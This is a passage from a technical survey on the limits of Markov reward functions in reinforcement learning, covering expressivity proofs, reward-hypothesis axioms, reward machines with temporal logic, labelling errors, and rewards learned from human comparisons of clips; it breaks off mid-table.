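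Abel and colleagues considered three definitions of a task in their 2021 paper. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, each of which must have a higher expected return than every unacceptable one. In a stricter version, the acceptable policies must also tie for best. A task can also be an ordering of policies from best to worst, which the expected returns must reproduce. Or it can be an ordering of trajectories, such as a preference for runs that reach the goal safely in under 30 steps or at least reach a halfway point in under 20. The policies are deterministic and choose each action based only on the current state.

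For each definition, they proved that there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward can express. Abel and Ho restate this as true of every finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with one state and two actions, a reward can favour either action or neither, and that covers every possible set of acceptable policies.

### Red on one shelf, blue on the other

The proof uses an environment with two states and two actions. It could represent a robot that moves back and forth between a left and a right shelf on a fixed timetable. At each stop the robot puts out red cups (action 1) or blue cups (action 2), and the state records only which shelf it is at. The task is to put a different colour on each shelf. If 12 stands for red on the left and blue on the right, the acceptable policies are 12 and 21, and the unacceptable ones are 11 and 22. Abel and colleagues compare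 this to XOR, the logical operation "one or the other but not both".

The robot's actions don't affect where it goes, so every policy visits each shelf equally often. Let w_L and w_R be the number of visits to the left and right shelves, with later visits discounted. If the robot starts on the left and γ is 0.9, w_L is 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … = 5.26, and w_R is 4.74. If r_L(1) is the reward for red on the left, and so on, the four returns are:

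V(12) = w_L × r_L(1) + w_R × r_R(2)

V(21) = w_L × r_L(2) + w_R × r_R(1)

V(11) = w_L × r_L(1) + w_R × r_R(1)

V(22) = w_L × r_L(2) + w_R × r_R(2)

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so

V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22)

If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. If the acceptable policies tied for best, the unacceptable ones would have to tie with them.

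For example, a reward of 1 for red on the left and 1 for blue on the right gives policy 12 a return of 10. But policy 21 gets 0, while the unacceptable policies get 5.26 and 4.74.

That reward may still be all the designer needs, since policy 12 performs the task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that a Markov reward can make any single policy of this kind the best one. Turner's post describes such a reward, which is given only for the desired action in each state. To write it, the designer must already know the right action in every state.

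Skalse and Abate also argue that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so a reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly. They therefore define a task as an ordering of all policies, which is a demanding standard because a designer has no opinion about most pairs. But the cup reward fails even a much weaker standard, since it ranks a fully acceptable policy below both failures.

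### Always moving in the same direction

A more natural example is a robot that must keep going round a loop, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Abel and colleagues describe this task in a blog post about their paper. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and its position doesn't show that.

Suppose the loop has eight cells, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for each step in either direction. It earns as much by shuttling between two neighbouring cells as by going round the loop. Giving different cells different rewards doesn't fix this. Let C be the sum of the eight rewards for stepping clockwise, one from each cell, and let D be the sum for stepping anticlockwise. Ignoring discounting, a robot that goes round clockwise averages C/8 per step, and one that goes round anticlockwise averages D/8.

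A robot that shuttles between two neighbouring cells collects one clockwise reward and one anticlockwise reward every two steps. There are eight pairs of neighbours, and together they use each of the 16 rewards once. The average over all eight shuttling robots is therefore (C + D)/16 per step, halfway between the averages for the two directions. At least one shuttling robot must earn at least this much, so it does at least as well as one of the robots going round. No choice of rewards can therefore make both directions better than every way of shuttling. This also holds with discounting.

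The paper's version uses an open grid. The state is the robot's coordinates, and the task is to keep moving in one direction, which can be left, right, up or down. If the robot can start anywhere, its coordinates don't show which way it has been moving.

If the robot always starts in the bottom left corner, its position sometimes shows which way it has been moving. A robot in the bottom row has been moving right, and one in the left column has been moving up. A reward for continuing along that row or column would distinguish straight paths from zigzags. The task is still inexpressible under Abel and colleagues' definition, because the definition also covers what a policy would do in cells it never reaches, and those choices can't affect its return.

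### Testing a task with linear programming

Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to test whether a reward exists for a given task. For each policy π, let ρ_π(s, a) be the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The policy's expected return is the sum of these numbers multiplied by the rewards. Each requirement that a good policy beats a bad one is then a linear inequality in the unknown rewards:

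Σ ρ_good(s, a) × R(s, a) ≥ Σ ρ_bad(s, a) × R(s, a) + ε

Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the rewards that make the margin ε as large as possible. If ε can't be above zero, no Markov reward expresses the task. For the two shelves, the requirements include V(12) ≥ V(11) + ε and V(21) ≥ V(22) + ε. Adding these gives V(12) + V(21) ≥ V(11) + V(22) + 2ε. Since V(12) + V(21) equals V(11) + V(22), this reduces to 0 ≥ 2ε, so no Markov reward expresses this task.

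The test only has to compare the acceptable policies with those that differ from an acceptable policy in exactly one state. With ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies, but if only two are acceptable, the test needs to compare them with at most 60 others. This is enough because any policy that isn't the best can be improved by changing its action in one state. A chain of such improvements leads from any bad policy to the best one, which has to be acceptable, so the chain must pass through one of the 60.

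The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided the rewards can take any value. If they must come from a fixed, finite list, the problem becomes NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

However, the test requires the exact probabilities of every transition and a list of acceptable policies. A designer who has both could give the agent an acceptable policy directly, so the test is more useful for theory than for practice. The resulting reward may also fail in another environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even when no single reward works in both.

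Abel and colleagues used the test to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. In small environments, usually with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They conclude that inexpressible tasks are not just contrived cases. But a random set of policies is unlike anything a person would ask for, so the experiment doesn't show how often designers run into inexpressible tasks.

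### When the reward hypothesis holds

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues object that defining a goal as a choice of policies leaves an intelligent agent little to work out. They start instead from the designer's preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles whose outcomes are histories. They prove that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms, and the theorem has a computer-checkable version. The first four axioms come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s.

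- **Completeness:** the designer can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than a coin toss between B and C.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
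- **Temporal γ-indifference:** if the same event t comes before A and before B, the preference between them becomes γ(t) times as strong, where γ(t) is between 0 and 1.

The first four axioms guarantee a utility function u, which gives every history a number so that the average of these numbers ranks the gambles. The fifth lets a designer build that number up one step at a time:

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

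This is the usual discounted return, except that the discount can vary from event to event.

The instruction to wash a cup before putting it away breaks the fifth axiom. The designer prefers the cup on the shelf rather than the counter if the robot has just washed it, but has the opposite preference if the robot has just poured coffee into it. A factor between 0 and 1 can weaken or cancel a preference but can't reverse it, so the axiom can't hold for both events. The two-shelf example breaks the axiom for the same reason, because the right colour for one shelf depends on what the robot put on the other.

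A limit on an average breaks independence instead. Suppose a factory may emit no more than 10 units of pollution per run on average. Plan A earns 5 and emits 10, while plan B earns 8 but emits 14, so the designer prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss before each run decides whether the factory stays shut, earning and emitting nothing. On average, plan A then earns 2.5 and emits 5, while plan B earns 4 and emits 7. Both are within the limit, so the designer now prefers B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that problems with such constraints don't always fit the reward hypothesis.

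Completeness is also open to doubt. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some goods, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable, yet a reward function has to measure both in the same units. They recommend that designers keep these restrictions in mind and consider other ways of describing goals. But an agent that has to act will still trade one good against the other, even if its reward function doesn't compare them.

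### Fairness, risk and a way back

It is hard to check whether a particular task satisfies the axioms, so Skalse and Abate studied three classes of task directly. They found that Markov rewards can express almost none of the tasks in these classes.

The first class combines several objectives. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the designer's ordering of policies only if that ordering comes from a weighted sum of the objectives. Suppose a robot begins each run by choosing which of two flats to clean, and the designer scores each policy by the lower of the two flats' average amounts of cleaning. Always choosing the same flat gives it 10 and the other 0, so the policy scores 0. Tossing a fair coin gives each flat an average of 5, so it scores 5. But under any single Markov reward, the coin toss has an expected return halfway between those of always choosing the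 first flat and always choosing the second, so it can't beat both.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) also object to the claim that a weighted sum is enough to handle several objectives. If the only options give the two flats 10 and 0, 4 and 4, or 0 and 10, no pair of positive weights makes 4 and 4 the best option. They recommend giving the agent a separate reward for each objective, which would also make it easier to change priorities later.

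The second class involves attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate's example is a choice between a certain return of 5 and a 50 per cent chance of 11. The gamble averages 5.5, but a cautious designer might prefer the certain 5. Economists represent this caution with a utility function that flattens as the return grows, such as the square root. The certain option then has a utility of √5 ≈ 2.24, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × √11 ≈ 1.66.

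A reward function assigns reward one step at a time. Taking the square root of each reward leaves five rewards of 1 with a total of 5 but reduces a single reward of 5 to 2.24, even though both originally totalled 5. Skalse and Abate prove that no other formula works either. If γ is at least 0.5 and a new Markov reward ranks all conceivable trajectories in the same order as the old one, the new return is the old return multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. The gamble therefore still has the higher average return. There are exceptions in environments where only some trajectories are possible, but using them requires detailed knowledge of the environment.

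Skalse and Abate call the third class modal tasks, because they concern what is possible as well as what happens. For example, a robot may be instructed to always be able to return to its starting point. It never has to go back, but it must not drop down a step it can't climb. In any one environment, a designer can write an ordinary reward for this by listing the states with no way back and penalising the robot for entering them. No single Markov reward works in all environments, because the same move may be reversible in one building and not in another.

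A single reward number also cannot express absolute priorities. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider a designer who rejects any increase in the probability of a disaster, whatever the benefit. This preference breaks the continuity axiom. If the penalty for a disaster is 1,000,000 points, an agent will accept any risk below one in a million to gain 1 point. A larger penalty lowers that threshold but never brings it to zero. Shakerinava and colleagues show that such preferences require a reward of two numbers, where the second matters only when options tie on the first.

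Perhaps few designers want this, though. A self-driving car with an absolute priority on avoiding crashes would stay parked whenever driving added any risk, so a large but finite penalty may be closer to what most people mean.

### Putting the history into the state

There is a simple reply to many of these examples. The definition of a Markov reward depends on what the state contains, so a designer can put the whole history into the state. Bowling and colleagues show that the first four axioms are then enough. If u(h) is the utility of the history h so far, the reward for the next event t is

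r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

If each step's reward is the change in the utility of the history so far, then without discounting, the rewards over a run add up to the utility of the whole history minus that of an empty one. Any ranking of histories by utility can therefore be written as a sum of rewards.

Treating each history as a state creates an enormous number of states. Ten original states give up to 10²⁰ sequences of length 20, and with four actions available at each step, the number of possible histories rises to 40²⁰, or about 10³². An agent trying a billion per second would need more than 10¹⁵ years to try them all. The history also grows at every step, so the agent never returns to the same state within a run. It can't use what it learned from one history in another unless it can recognise that the two are similar. A neural network can sometimes recognise such similarities,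 but the designer still has to write a utility function for whole histories, which may be no easier than the original problem.

Most tasks need only a small part of the history. For the loop, storing the direction of the robot's first step is enough. With eight cells and three possible records (clockwise, anticlockwise or not yet moved), there are at most 24 states. A reward of 1 for each step in the recorded direction, including the first step, then makes going round either way better than any shuttling. *Rewarding Behaviors* describes a way to build such compact memories automatically.

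The same task can therefore be impossible to express with one description of the state and easy to express with another. The ordinary state is often enough, even for behaviour that unfolds over time. A reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches an exit produces a whole route, and a reward for forward speed can produce a walking gait if the state includes the positions and speeds of the joints. Even a backflip may need no added memory, since the robot's angle and speed of rotation are part of its physical state. Earlier steps may also leave a record in the world. A robot has to build a tower from the bottom up, but each floor is still there when it adds the next.

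Memory can also solve the cautious designer's problem. If the state includes the total reward so far, each new reward can be the resulting increase in the square root of the total, and the certain 5 then beats the gamble. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses a similar device, "stock augmentation", which adds a record of past rewards to the state. Other failures remain however much the agent remembers:

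| Goal | Does memory make it expressible? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Different colours on two shelves | Yes | The state can store the last colour used |
| Same direction round a loop | Yes | The state can store the first direction |
| A certain 5 over a 50 per cent chance of 11 | Yes | The state can store the total so far |
| Best average for the worse-off flat | No | The goal compares averages over many runs, and each reward depends on only one |
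| No extra risk of disaster for any benefit | No | No finite penalty is large enough |
| Always able to return, in any building | No | The robot's past doesn't determine which ways back exist |

A better record of the run does not solve the last three. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for some tasks that have several objectives or require keeping options open. These algorithms optimise something other than the sum of a single Markov reward.

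## Giving the reward a memory: reward machines and temporal logic

Adding memory to the state makes many history-dependent tasks expressible, but the designer still has to decide what to store and when to update it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) credit *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) with the first study of non-Markovian (history-dependent) rewards and with the idea of representing them as finite-state machines. In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines and a learning algorithm that uses their structure.

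### A machine for moving in one direction

A reward machine has a finite set of memory states and a list of events. For each combination of memory state and event, a rule gives the next memory state and the reward. A separate program, the labelling function, detects which events occur at each step.

Take the robot on an open grid that may choose any direction but must then keep to it. The events are the four possible moves, and the machine needs six memory states: "start", one for each direction, and "failed". These are the rules for "start", "right" and "failed":

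| Memory state | Event | Next memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | any move | the direction of that move | 1 |
| right | right | right | 1 |
| right | any other move | failed | 0 |
| failed | any move | failed | 0 |

The rules for "left", "up" and "down" follow the same pattern as those for "right". Suppose the robot starts in cell (3, 3) and moves right, right, up and right:

| Cell | Move | Memory before | Memory after | Reward |
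|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | right | start | right | 1 |
| (4, 3) | right | right | right | 1 |
| (5, 3) | up | right | failed | 0 |
| (5, 4) | right | failed | failed | 0 |

This run earns 2, while four moves in any single direction earn 4.

The robot got no reward for moving up from (5, 3), but a robot that had arrived there from below would have got a reward of 1 for the same move. Once the state includes the memory, a Markov reward can differ between the two robots, because the first is in (5, 3) with "right" and the second is in (5, 3) with "up".

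Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, make the general argument by constructing a new environment whose states are pairs (s, u) of an environment state s and a memory state u. The probability of moving from (s, u) to (s′, u′) is the usual probability of moving from s to s′ if that step takes the machine from u to u′, and zero otherwise. The next pair and the reward then depend only on the current pair and the action, so ordinary learning algorithms work. On a grid of 100 cells there are at most 600 pairs.

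The agent has to receive the memory state too. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) tested this in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, using a small grid where an agent had to visit four letters in order. Agents that received the memory state learned the task, but agents without it never did so reliably. A list of recent states is not always a good substitute. In a task that required visiting two offices in order and then returning to the start, Krug and Neider gave a neural network the last 100 states, which should have been enough, but it still did worse than agents with a reward machine.

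An algorithm that knows the reward machine can also learn faster. When the robot moves up from (5, 3), the algorithm can work out the reward for that move in each of the six memory states and learn from all six cases at once.

### From formulas to machines

Writing a machine by hand gets tedious for longer tasks. Linear temporal logic, which adds words about time to ordinary logic, is a shorter notation that a program can translate into a machine. Let "wash" mean that the robot washes the cup at the current step, "shelf" that it puts the cup on the shelf, and "break" that it breaks the cup. The symbol ¬ means "not".

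| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F shelf | Eventually, the robot puts the cup on the shelf. |
| G ¬break | The robot never breaks the cup (at every step, "break" is false). |
| ¬shelf U wash | The robot doesn't shelve the cup until it has washed it, and it does wash it at some point. |

"Wash the cup before putting it away" then becomes (¬shelf U wash) ∧ F shelf, where ∧ means "and". One way to build the machine is to work out, after each event, what the robot still has to do:

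| Remaining requirement | After "wash" | After "shelf" | After neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| (¬shelf U wash) ∧ F shelf | F shelf | impossible | no change |
| F shelf | no change | done | no change |

Each distinct remainder becomes a memory state, so this machine has four, including "done" and "impossible", which it never leaves once it reaches them. To complete the machine, we add a reward of 1 for reaching "done". Unlike the scheme that gave a point each for washing and shelving, this reward gives nothing for doing them in the wrong order and nothing extra for washing twice. It doesn't account for a cup that gets dirty again on the way to the shelf, because the formula doesn't mention that.

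Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026), in *DeepDFA*, note that in the worst case the machine's size can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length. A function like 2^(2ⁿ) already exceeds four billion at n = 5. In practice, though, the machines are often small. The notation can't describe everything a finite machine can do. For example, no formula of this kind can check whether a robot has pressed a button an even number of times, but a machine with two memory states can.

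### Goals with no deadline

A task that must be done "eventually" has no deadline, which makes it hard to guarantee that an agent will learn it. Suppose a robot must eventually reach a charging station, and can press a left or right button at each step. In world A, each press of the left button has a one-in-a-million chance of taking the robot to the station, and each press of the right button has the same chance of trapping it for ever. In world B, the buttons are swapped. In either world, the robot will succeed with probability 1 if it always presses the correct button, and will never succeed if it always presses the wrong one.

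After 10,000 presses, there is a 99 per cent chance that nothing has happened, and the robot can't tell which world it is in. More practice doesn't solve the problem in general, because for any fixed number of presses there are worlds where a press is even less likely to do anything. Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in 2021 that the same difficulty affects every formula that can't always be decided within some fixed number of steps. For such formulas, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a limited amount of experience in an arbitrary environment.

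The result concerns the worst case. If the designer knew that each press had at least a 1 per cent chance of doing something, 500 presses would almost certainly reveal which button was which. A time limit on each run also removes the problem, as does discounting. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for reaching the station, always pressing the correct button has a value of only about 0.0001, so choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference to the expected return.

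Littman and colleagues built discounting into the logic in 2017. In their version, "eventually" has a random deadline, with a fixed chance of expiring at each step. This makes the goal easier to learn but also changes it. Suppose the chance of expiry is 1 per cent per step, and a robot can take a safe route of 300 steps or a shortcut of 10 steps that fails half the time. The robot would meet the deadline about 5 per cent of the time on the safe route and 45 per cent on the shortcut, so it should take the shortcut, even though the safe route is better under an ordinary "eventually".

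### Six ways to walk

Reward machines have worked well on a physical robot. *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies Using Logical Rules* (DeFazio, Hayamizu and Zhang, 2024) used them to teach a four-legged robot six gaits, including two new ones. The machine used four basic facts, one for each foot, about whether that foot was touching the ground.

In a trot, the front left and back right feet leave the ground together, followed by the other two. The machine for this gait uses two memory states to record which pair was last in the air. If it was the front left and back right pair, the robot makes progress only by lifting the other two feet while keeping that pair on the ground. Three of the gaits needed two memory states, and none needed more than five. The alternative would have been to give the policy a long list of past sensor readings. The policy chooses an action 50 times a second, so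 even half a second between poses would mean 25 past readings.

At most time steps, the robot received a walking reward for matching a commanded speed without wasting energy. When it reached the next pose in the gait, DeFazio and colleagues multiplied that time step's reward by 1,000, which gave the robot an incentive to step as fast as possible. A full training run lasted 20 seconds, or 1,000 time steps. If the walking reward were always 1, a run with 50 pose changes would earn 50,950 and a run with 100 would earn 100,900.

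DeFazio and colleagues therefore set a minimum number of steps between changes of pose. They also added a timer to the state, since otherwise the reward would again have depended on information the state lacked. An operator can speed up or slow down the gait by changing the minimum while the robot is walking. During training, a foot counted as in the air only if it was more than 3 centimetres off the ground, so the robot couldn't earn the bonus by barely lifting its feet.

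The policies trained in simulation on uneven ground for about 100 million steps per gait, or 150 million for the slowest to learn. For all six gaits, agents that received the machine's memory state gained reward faster than agents that didn't, and the gap was larger for the more complicated gaits. The researchers then ran all six gaits on a real robot, a Unitree A1.

### When the labelling function is wrong

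The walking robot has force sensors in its feet, so detecting the events was easy. With only a camera, the labelling function has to find events in images, which brings back the difficulties of writing a reward over pixels. In an example from Umili and colleagues, a robot on a grid must visit a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door, while avoiding lava. A reward machine can record which objects the robot has visited, but the labelling function still has to recognise them in the image.

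Umili and colleagues train an image classifier to do this without labelled images. The agent starts with the correct machine and observes the true reward at each step. Training adjusts the classifier until the machine's predicted rewards match the observed ones. This can help an agent in a game that already gives the right reward, but not a designer who needs the labelling function to compute the reward.

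Memory also makes the effects of detection errors last longer. If a one-step reward function mistakes a cup in front of the shelf for a cup on it, the reward is wrong only while the mistake lasts. But if the labelling function reports "wash" when the robot hasn't washed the cup, the machine moves to "F shelf" and stays there, so the robot can earn the full reward by shelving a dirty cup. A false report of "shelf" at the start sends the machine to "impossible", and the robot can no longer earn any reward.

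If the chance of an error is 2 per cent at each step and errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 50 steps is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

Some errors are harmless, such as a false report of washing after the robot has already washed the cup. In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) measured the effect of errors by adding them to correct labels on a grid with six coloured shapes. In one task, the agent had to visit all six in an order set by their colours. In the other, it had to visit three colours in order and avoid triangles. When each label had a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the machine ended up in a wrong memory state in 46 per cent of runs on the ordering task, and the agent's success rate fell from 98 to 55 per cent. On the avoidance task, the machine ended up in a wrong state in 37 per cent of runs, and the success rate fell from 95 to 70 per cent.

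Errors in real images are often not independent. Glare on a drawer might fool a detector for a hundred steps in a row. For the same average error rate, fewer runs would then contain an error, but looking again wouldn't correct it.

Parac and Ardon reduce the damage by keeping a probability for each memory state instead of committing to one. In their worked example, an agent has to reach a red object, and every object is either a circle or a triangle. The detector reports a feature 90 per cent of the time when it is present and 5 per cent of the time when it is absent. Suppose it reports red but no shape. Either the agent is on an empty cell and "red" is a false alarm, or it is on a red object and the detector missed the shape. Most cells are empty, so the probability that the agent hasn't reached a red object is 94 per cent. If the detector reports both red and a circle, the probability that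 the agent has reached a red object is 84 per cent. With this method and a 2 per cent error rate, agents succeeded on the two tasks 79 and 85 per cent of the time.

### Building the machine from a sentence

*RM-VLM* also automates much of the designer's work. A language model, Gemma-4-31B, receives a task description such as "Open both the drawer and the window" and a description of the scene and its physical constraints. It writes a list of events and then a reward machine. In 114 of 120 attempts, covering 12 tasks, the machine was equivalent to one written by an expert. The other six were malformed in ways a program can detect, such as two conflicting rules applying at once. When the model received the expert's list of events, all 120 machines were correct.

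The same model, which also accepts images, then acts as the labelling function. In a simulated scene with a robot arm, it was right 99.3 per cent of the time about whether a cube was in the drawer, but only 74.6 per cent about whether the drawer was open and 59.0 per cent about whether the window was fully open. The window result was worse than always answering "no", which would have been right 63.9 per cent of the time because the window was fully open in 36.1 per cent of the images.

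Parac and Ardon compared four sources of reward on this scene. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Task | Model judges the whole task | Machine, labels trusted | Machine, with probabilities | Machine, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 73 | 59 | 98 | 98 |
| Close and lock both | 10 | 16 | 53 | 97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 6 | 84 | 87 | 86 |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 2 | 53 | 73 | 72 |

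The "whole task" column shows the better of two methods that have the model judge progress or success on the full instruction. Breaking the task into events helped a great deal, and tracking probabilities made up for the labelling errors on three of the four tasks. It did not do so on the closing and locking task, which required the model to recognise a closed drawer and window. A different learning algorithm reached 92 per cent on that task with the same labels, but did worse on the two cube tasks.

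Parac and Ardon trained these policies with expert-written machines and events instead of the machines that the language model had written, so the experiments tested the two halves of the method separately. Tracking probabilities also requires the detector's error rates, which they estimated by comparing its answers with true labels. The images showed the robot arm as transparent, which made it less likely to hide an object from the camera.

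The robot scene is also a limited test because its policies learned from a fixed collection of recorded runs. They could not try new behaviour during training and get rewarded when it triggered a false label. In *CriticHack*, by contrast, the robot kept acting and receiving rewards, and opening the wrong drawer became more common. The results for *RM-VLM* therefore don't show how reliable its labels would be if a policy could learn to exploit them.

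### Other kinds of machine

Krug and Neider remove the labelling function by letting the machine test the numbers in the state directly. A rule might check whether 5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6 to decide whether a robot is in a certain office. Their algorithm can also infer these limits from the rewards the agent receives. In a version of the office task with continuous positions, the limits it found for one office were within about 0.002 of the true ones. This works because x and y already describe the robot's position, whereas the brightness values in a camera image don't describe it directly. Their experiments used positions and speeds, not images.

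Corazza and colleagues deal with noise in the reward itself. Their agent has to find equipment, dig up gold or platinum and take it to a market where prices vary. It has to infer the reward machine from the events and rewards it observes. An earlier method added memory states to account for every change in price, so its machines kept growing and it ran out of time. The new method treats rewards within a known margin of each other as equivalent, and it learned the best policy. It assumes that the events are correct, so it would not fix a false report that the agent had found equipment.

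A finite machine also can't count without limit. Suppose an agent must visit B exactly as many times as it has visited A. There are eleven possible counts from 0 to 10, so a machine with ten memory states must be in the same state after two different numbers of visits to A, and from then on it can't require different numbers of visits to B. Donnelly and colleagues solve this with a monitoring language that can store numbers. In their test, a letter on the grid gave the agent a number N, and the agent later had to visit another letter N times. It learned to do so for every N up to 10. Machines with simple counters failed above 3, but only because the researchers had not defined larger numbers for them. However, storing numbers can create infinitely many memory states, in which case the usual guarantees that learning will converge no longer apply. The experiments also used only small grids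 and a limited range of numbers.

Other tasks depend on how long something lasts. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses a logic that can express durations and measured quantities, such as a cart staying left of centre for 300 steps. In one experiment, a cart balancing a pole had to go to region A on the left and then stay in region B on the right. It earned 1 point per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 while in B.

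Some agents went to A and stayed there, earning about 800 points per run, although completing the task earned about 3,000. The machine tracked the right events and its reward favoured completing the task, but learning had stalled at collecting the 2 points per step, much as the Lego arm held on to its brick. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues added a second machine that ended the run if the cart stayed on the left for 300 steps, starting at any point between steps 100 and 200. All ten training runs then reached about 3,000 points.

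## Rewards learned from judgements of whole clips

To build a reward machine, a designer has to name every event that matters and write down how they should follow one another. This is hard for a backflip, because few people could specify how fast the body should turn or when the legs should bend. Most people can still tell a good backflip from a bad one. Judging is easier because a person only has to assess the attempt in front of them, while a definition has to cover every movement the robot might try. In preference-based reward learning, a person therefore compares short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a neural network learns a reward that accounts for their choices.

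### A backflip in code

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried this in 2017 with Hopper, a simulated robot that has a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, and moves in two dimensions. For comparison, they also wrote a backflip reward by hand, which OpenAI published:

reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × vel_act + 0.05 × backslide)

The code computes the four terms from the simulator's observations (ob) and the agent's actions (a). The documentation page Gymnasium's *Hopper* lists what each number means:

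| Term | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| backroll | −ob[7] | how fast the torso is rotating backwards |
| height | ob[0] | height of the torso |
| vel_act | a[0] × ob[8] + a[1] × ob[9] + a[2] × ob[10] | torque at each joint times that joint's speed, a measure of how hard the motors are driving the movement |
| backslide | −ob[5] | how fast the torso is travelling backwards |

The documentation doesn't give the positive direction of rotation, so "backwards" in the first row relies on the name of the term.

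The first term matters most. Each step lasts 0.008 seconds, and a full turn is about 6.28 radians. A robot rotating backwards at 5 radians per second needs 157 steps for a full turn and earns 157 × 5 = 785 points, ignoring the other terms. At 10 radians per second it needs half as many steps but earns twice as much at each one, so the turn is still worth 785 points. Rocking back and forth earns nothing, because the forward movement cancels the backward one. The total therefore measures how far the robot has turned backwards, and the robot can keep increasing it only by flipping repeatedly.

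The other terms adjust the size of the reward. The height term adds 45 per cent when the torso is 1.5 metres up and 6 per cent when it is 0.2 metres up, so turning in the air gets a larger reward than rolling along the floor.

The formula doesn't describe a good backflip. By the same simplified count, a robot that turns once and lands on its foot gets 785 points, while one that turns one and a half times and lands on its head gets 1,178. Landing well raises the score only by letting the robot jump again. OpenAI's researchers found that this reward worked, but the flip it produced was "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from comparisons.

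The researchers spent two hours writing the reward code. The learned reward needed about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, or under four seconds each, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. This is a single case, and the researchers themselves made the comparisons and judged how elegant the results were. Neither time includes the work of building a system that can learn from comparisons, though other tasks can reuse that system.

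### Learning from pairs of clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the method. It trains a policy and a reward model, which are both neural networks, through three processes that run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the simulator and learns, by ordinary reinforcement learning, to maximise the rewards that the reward model predicts.
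2. The system cuts clips of one to two seconds from these runs and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie or declines to compare them.
3. The reward model trains on all the answers so far, and the policy continues with the updated rewards.

To connect rewards with choices, the method adds up the predicted rewards of all the steps in a clip. If R(A) and R(B) are the totals for clips A and B, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

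P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Suppose the robot flips and lands in clip A but falls on its back in clip B, and the reward model gives them total rewards of 2 and 1. It then predicts a 0.73 probability that a person will pick A. As with a success classifier, the training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice, here 0.31 if they pick A and 1.31 if they pick B. Either way, training raises the rewards for steps like those in the chosen clip and lowers them for steps like those in the other.

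People sometimes press the wrong key, so Christiano and colleagues assume that 10 per cent of answers are random. The predicted probability of any answer is then at least 0.05, so a single mistake can add at most 3.0 to the loss.

Showing people random pairs would waste some of their time on obvious cases, so the system trains several reward models, usually three, on different random samples of the answers. It considers ten times as many pairs as it needs and shows the person those for which the models' predictions differ most. If the three models predict that the person will prefer one backflip with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, an answer is more informative than if all three predict 0.8. This is only a rough guide to which questions are useful, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

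Collecting comparisons throughout training mattered more. When the researchers used comparisons only from the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the rallies went on and on.

On eight simulated robotics tasks that already had a reward, agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on that reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the robotics tasks, though, clips were much more useful than single frames, which would have required many more comparisons to get the same results.

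### Whole clips, one-step scores

The person judges a clip as a whole, but the reward model scores each step separately and adds up the scores. (In the Atari games, it scored the last four frames together.) It therefore has the same limits as any other Markov reward. Take the robot that should put red cups on one shelf and blue cups on the other, in either arrangement. Suppose each clip shows one visit to each shelf, and the person makes two comparisons:

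| Better clip (left, right) | Worse clip (left, right) | Difference in predicted total |
|---|---|---|
| red, blue | red, red | d |
| blue, red | blue, blue | −d |

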